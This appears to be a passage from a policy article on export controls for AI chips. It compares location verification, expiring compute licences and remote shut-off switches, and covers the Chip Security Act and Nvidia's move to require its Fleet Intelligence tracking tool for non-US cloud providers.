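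Slow networks can make a chip look further away than it is. An extra ten milliseconds of delay adds 1,500 kilometres to the possible distance, so a compliant data centre on a congested line might fail to prove its location. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that fewer than 500 servers could give good accuracy worldwide, and that Nvidia would only need to update the chips' built-in software.

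The location check reports where a chip is without stopping anything. Some proposals would also disable a chip that can't prove it is in a permitted region, which would make the check a hard block.

An expiring licence gives a chip a budget of computation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a central authority that would renew these budgets and could refuse to do so if the risk had grown. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second performs about 2.6 × 10²¹ operations in 30 days. A training run of 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, would take 1,000 such chips nearly four months. With monthly renewals, the authority would have three chances to stop the run.

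In one design, the added circuits would be 10,000 security blocks of 40,000 transistors each, or about half a per cent of the transistors on an Nvidia H100. Time is a larger obstacle than circuit size. Ansari cites estimates that development would take 18 months to four years and that the chips would need another four years to spread. The research organisation RAND studied a version in which a chip with an expired licence would run at 1 per cent of its normal speed. A job with an hour left would need about four days, so a failure at the renewal office could disrupt thousands of innocent users at once.

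An expiring licence stops a chip when no approval arrives. A remote shut-off can stop it sooner, on command, but only if the signal reaches the chip. Some designs also blow tiny fuses if they detect tampering, which destroys the chip. Each false alarm would destroy a chip worth $36,000 to $50,000, based on the value implied by the smuggling estimate. Ansari argues that these systems should be designed to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspections do, because tamper-proof hardware is unrealistic.

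### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

Of these designs, only location checks are close to becoming law. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Faisal. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to this, but the measure isn't law yet.

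Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three ways to comply with the bill: site inspections, company statements, and the timed messages described above. The first two don't require signals from the chip, which helps data centres that have no outside connection, but a written statement is much easier to falsify than a signal delay. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence that a chip had been diverted.

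The same article reports conflicting public and private accounts of whether chip tracking is feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm this.

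Nvidia has since moved from offering the software to requiring it. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) described an optional update in December 2025. Nvidia later made monitoring a condition of official partner status for cloud providers in Southeast Asia, according to reports covered in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November 2026, it announced that all "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence tool.

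Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia's announcement gave no start date, list of chips or consequence for companies that refuse. The tool relies on signed reports that only Nvidia's two newest chip families support. At best, it locates a chip to within about 20 miles, which is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China but not one data centre from its neighbour. It also can't identify who is using the chip, so a Chinese company that rents computing time in Malaysia would look like any other customer.

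More than 100,000 chips now run the software, fewer than the median estimate of chips smuggled in 2024 alone. That count doesn't show how many smuggled chips the software detects, because smugglers don't volunteer their chips for monitoring. Requiring the tool may help mainly by letting investigators treat a chip that doesn't report as suspicious. But if 1 per cent of 100,000 legally held chips are offline for repairs on a given day, investigators would have 1,000 false leads. The supplier in Malaysia said it would gladly adopt the tool if that helped customers get approval. Monitoring can therefore be worth the burden for honest buyers if it gives them more access.

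### The dispute over shut-off switches

Nvidia accepts tracking that the customer knows about but opposes any means of disabling a chip from outside. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that such a control creates a single point of failure that hackers could exploit. The company's chips run in medical scanners and air-traffic radar as well as AI data centres, so one stolen key could do harm far beyond AI. Nvidia compares the idea to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with built-in access for the US government. Researchers found serious flaws in that device.

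The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that this argument is against something the bill doesn't contain. It says a location check can't slow or disable a chip, and collects less information than the temperature and power data that operators already gather. The group also says that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the text it quotes only bars reading the bill as requiring a mechanism that hinders the chip, such as a kill switch. A company would still be free to add one.

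Both sides are largely right, but about different designs. Nvidia's objection is strong against a remote shut-off or an expiring licence, because one error or theft could stop many chips at once. It is weak against a location check whose false alarms lead to a phone call. But what makes the check safe also limits it, because a smuggled chip keeps working after it fails the check. Any penalty has to come from customs officers, courts or a supplier that refuses further sales.

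Proposals to share control are meant to address part of Nvidia's objection. Several governments might have to approve a shut-off, so that no single one could use it as a weapon. This would reduce the danger of abuse and theft but make a fast response harder, and nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail.

Foreign buyers can come to distrust a chip even if it has no remote off switch. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, August 2025) quotes a report that China's cyber regulator had summoned Nvidia over its H20 chips. The regulator cited unnamed American AI experts as saying that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely. Nvidia denied this, but buyers in China can't easily check the denial, and even a law that required only tracking would make it harder to believe. That gives foreign buyers another reason to look for a supplier outside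 American control, a form of displacement that may take years to appear in the figures.
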